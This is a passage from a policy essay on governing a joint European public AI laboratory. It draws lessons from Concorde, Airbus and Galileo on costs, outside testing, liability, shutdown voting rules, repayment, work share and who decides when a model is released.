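Costs also change quickly. CFG estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold each year. Concorde's estimated development cost took about 11 years to grow that much after adjusting for inflation. The comparison isn't exact, because Concorde's cost rose for a single aircraft, while each new frontier model is more capable than the last. But staying at the frontier would create a similar problem for a joint project. At CFG's rate, a budget of €1 billion for one model would have to grow to about €12 billion for a model two years later, so partner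 states could soon be paying for something very different from what they had approved.

### Certification and harm to outsiders

An aviation authority has to certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. AI developers do not need similar outside approval to release a general-purpose model in Europe or the United States. The EU's AI Act does require developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties would apply to a joint project that released such a model in the EU, but the project's managers would still decide when the model was ready.

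Governments have not agreed on shared testing either. In September and October 2026 the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, asked the other G7 countries to set up a group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. The United States would not join a common statement and wanted to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays a Politico Europe report. A White House official called the proposal vague and expressed concern about bureaucracy. France planned to try again in December.

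The partner states could test the project's models themselves. France, for example, has a national institute for evaluating AI. But governments would be judging whether models they had paid for were safe to sell, so their testers would need protection from the ministries trying to recover the money.

Outside approval does not guarantee safety. Regulators certified the 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes, though they could at least ground the aircraft afterwards. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so a project committed to open science would have even more reason to test its models before publishing them.

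Concorde's commercial failure mainly cost taxpayers money. A hurried AI release could harm people who had never used the model, for instance if criminals used it to attack a hospital's computers. A levy doesn't account for this harm, because the government would collect the same sum from a harmful sale as from a harmless one. The victims would bear the losses unless the law made someone compensate them.

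Galileo's negotiators never settled who would compensate people harmed by a faulty signal, whereas the members of the Airbus partnership were jointly liable for its debts. If the partner states in an AI project accepted joint liability for harm, each would have a financial reason to prefer a later, safer release. However, states might refuse to join on those terms.

### Break points

A planned shutdown only works if someone can trigger it. The governments behind Airbus made the launch conditional on 75 orders, then launched a different aircraft that had no orders. With seven partner states, the rule for voting on a shutdown matters a great deal.

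Suppose each government has an 80 per cent chance of wanting to end a failing project and a 90 per cent chance of wanting to continue a good one. If they decide independently, the results are:

| Rule | Chance that a failing project ends | Chance that a good project continues |
|---|---|---|
| It ends only if all seven agree | 21% | Almost 100% |
| Four of the seven decide | 97% | Over 99% |
| It continues only if all seven agree | Almost 100% | 48% |

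Real governments bargain with each other and see the same evidence, so their decisions would not be independent, but a majority can still correct for one or two governments that misjudge the project or are afraid to take the blame for ending it. Britain and France could not use majority rule for Concorde because there were only two of them.

One state may still want to leave the project when the others wish to continue. The agreement could let it leave at fixed dates without paying damages, provided it had paid its share of the costs up to then. Those dates should probably come about once a year, because the cost of frontier models is rising so fast. The EU has set a similar time limit on its support for EUROPA, an Italian-led group building a large open model. According to aicentral, it gave the group up to 2.5 per cent of Europe's public supercomputing capacity for one year, so any further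 support would need a new decision.

Frequent opportunities to withdraw can delay a project and make it harder to recruit staff. Tan and colleagues blame unsteady political support for delays to Galileo and to ITER, an international fusion project. Researchers may not leave secure jobs for a laboratory that could close within a year. One solution would be to guarantee salaries for several years and review only the much larger spending on computing.

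The agreement should also specify who keeps the models if a state leaves. Unlike Airbus's factories, trained models can be copied, so a departing state could take a complete set. This makes the assets easier to divide fairly, but it makes a dangerous model harder to secure, because each departure could create another copy outside the project's control.

### Repayment

| Repayment rule | Example from aerospace | Likely effect on an AI release |
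|---|---|---|
| Levy on each sale | Most launch aid | Funders gain from early release and high volume |
| Fixed schedule | £50 million of the A320 loan | No single release date matters, but the project needs income when payments fall due |
| Return of capital to members | Intelsat | Little pressure from members' own use, more from sales to outsiders |
| None | Ariane 6 subsidy | No financial reason to hurry, though rivalry remains |

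EFAI's non-profit form rules out dividends, but its public funders could still take a share of the sale price if a foreign firm bought one of the companies it creates. This would have returned some public money in a case like Silo AI's. It would also give governments an interest in making the companies attractive to buyers, which would be awkward for a project meant to keep technology in Europe.

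Boursorama reports that the European Commission is working on another possible form of ownership, a fund that could buy stakes in AI and chip companies. If the fund invested in companies that came out of the laboratory, the EU would gain from their profits as a shareholder. This would give it a commercial interest, which the laboratory itself was designed to avoid.

### Work share

Tan and colleagues would let members specialise over time, with some training models and others testing or running them, which is more flexible than the fixed percentages of the 1967 Airbus agreement. But they also want each country to have its own national entity with strong political support, and those entities would probably lobby against losing work to a better laboratory elsewhere.

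In EFAI, governments may argue over computing time. Libnanews reports that they have not said how many hours each would contribute or which sites would provide them. A state that supplied a fifth of the hours might expect a fifth of the projects. Letting the laboratory allocate time on scientific merit would avoid this, although governments could still pressure it by threatening to withhold their computers.

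Political demands can also shape the product. EUROPA has to cover all 24 official EU languages, an obligation that private developers don't have. The requirement serves speakers of smaller languages that the market may neglect, so it is easier to defend than building Concorde on two assembly lines. But if the partner states compare the project with private rivals, they should allow for the extra work.

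### Who sets the release date

Boeing's managers kept a countdown clock for the 737 MAX, and Amery announced a date for Concorde on the day he signed the treaty. Managers and ministers whose reputations depend on meeting a date are not well placed to decide when an AI model is ready. CFG's CERN for AI would have one independent expert board for its mission and another for scaling and deployment, which could publicly question a hurried release. The boards would guide the institution, but member countries would keep ultimate control.

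A stronger rule would give an independent board the power to delay a release. The board's budget and appointments would not depend on sales, and the partner states could overrule it only by a published vote. They could still release a model in an emergency, but would have to accept responsibility for doing so.

EFAI's founders will also have to decide whether such a rule should cover the companies the laboratory creates. The laboratory may be free to take its time, but the companies will need customers and investors, and they will choose their own release dates unless their licences restrict them. The founders could make outside testing a condition of using the laboratory's models, but they would have to write this into the licences before the first companies left. The condition would do little good if the laboratory had already published the same models for anyone to use.
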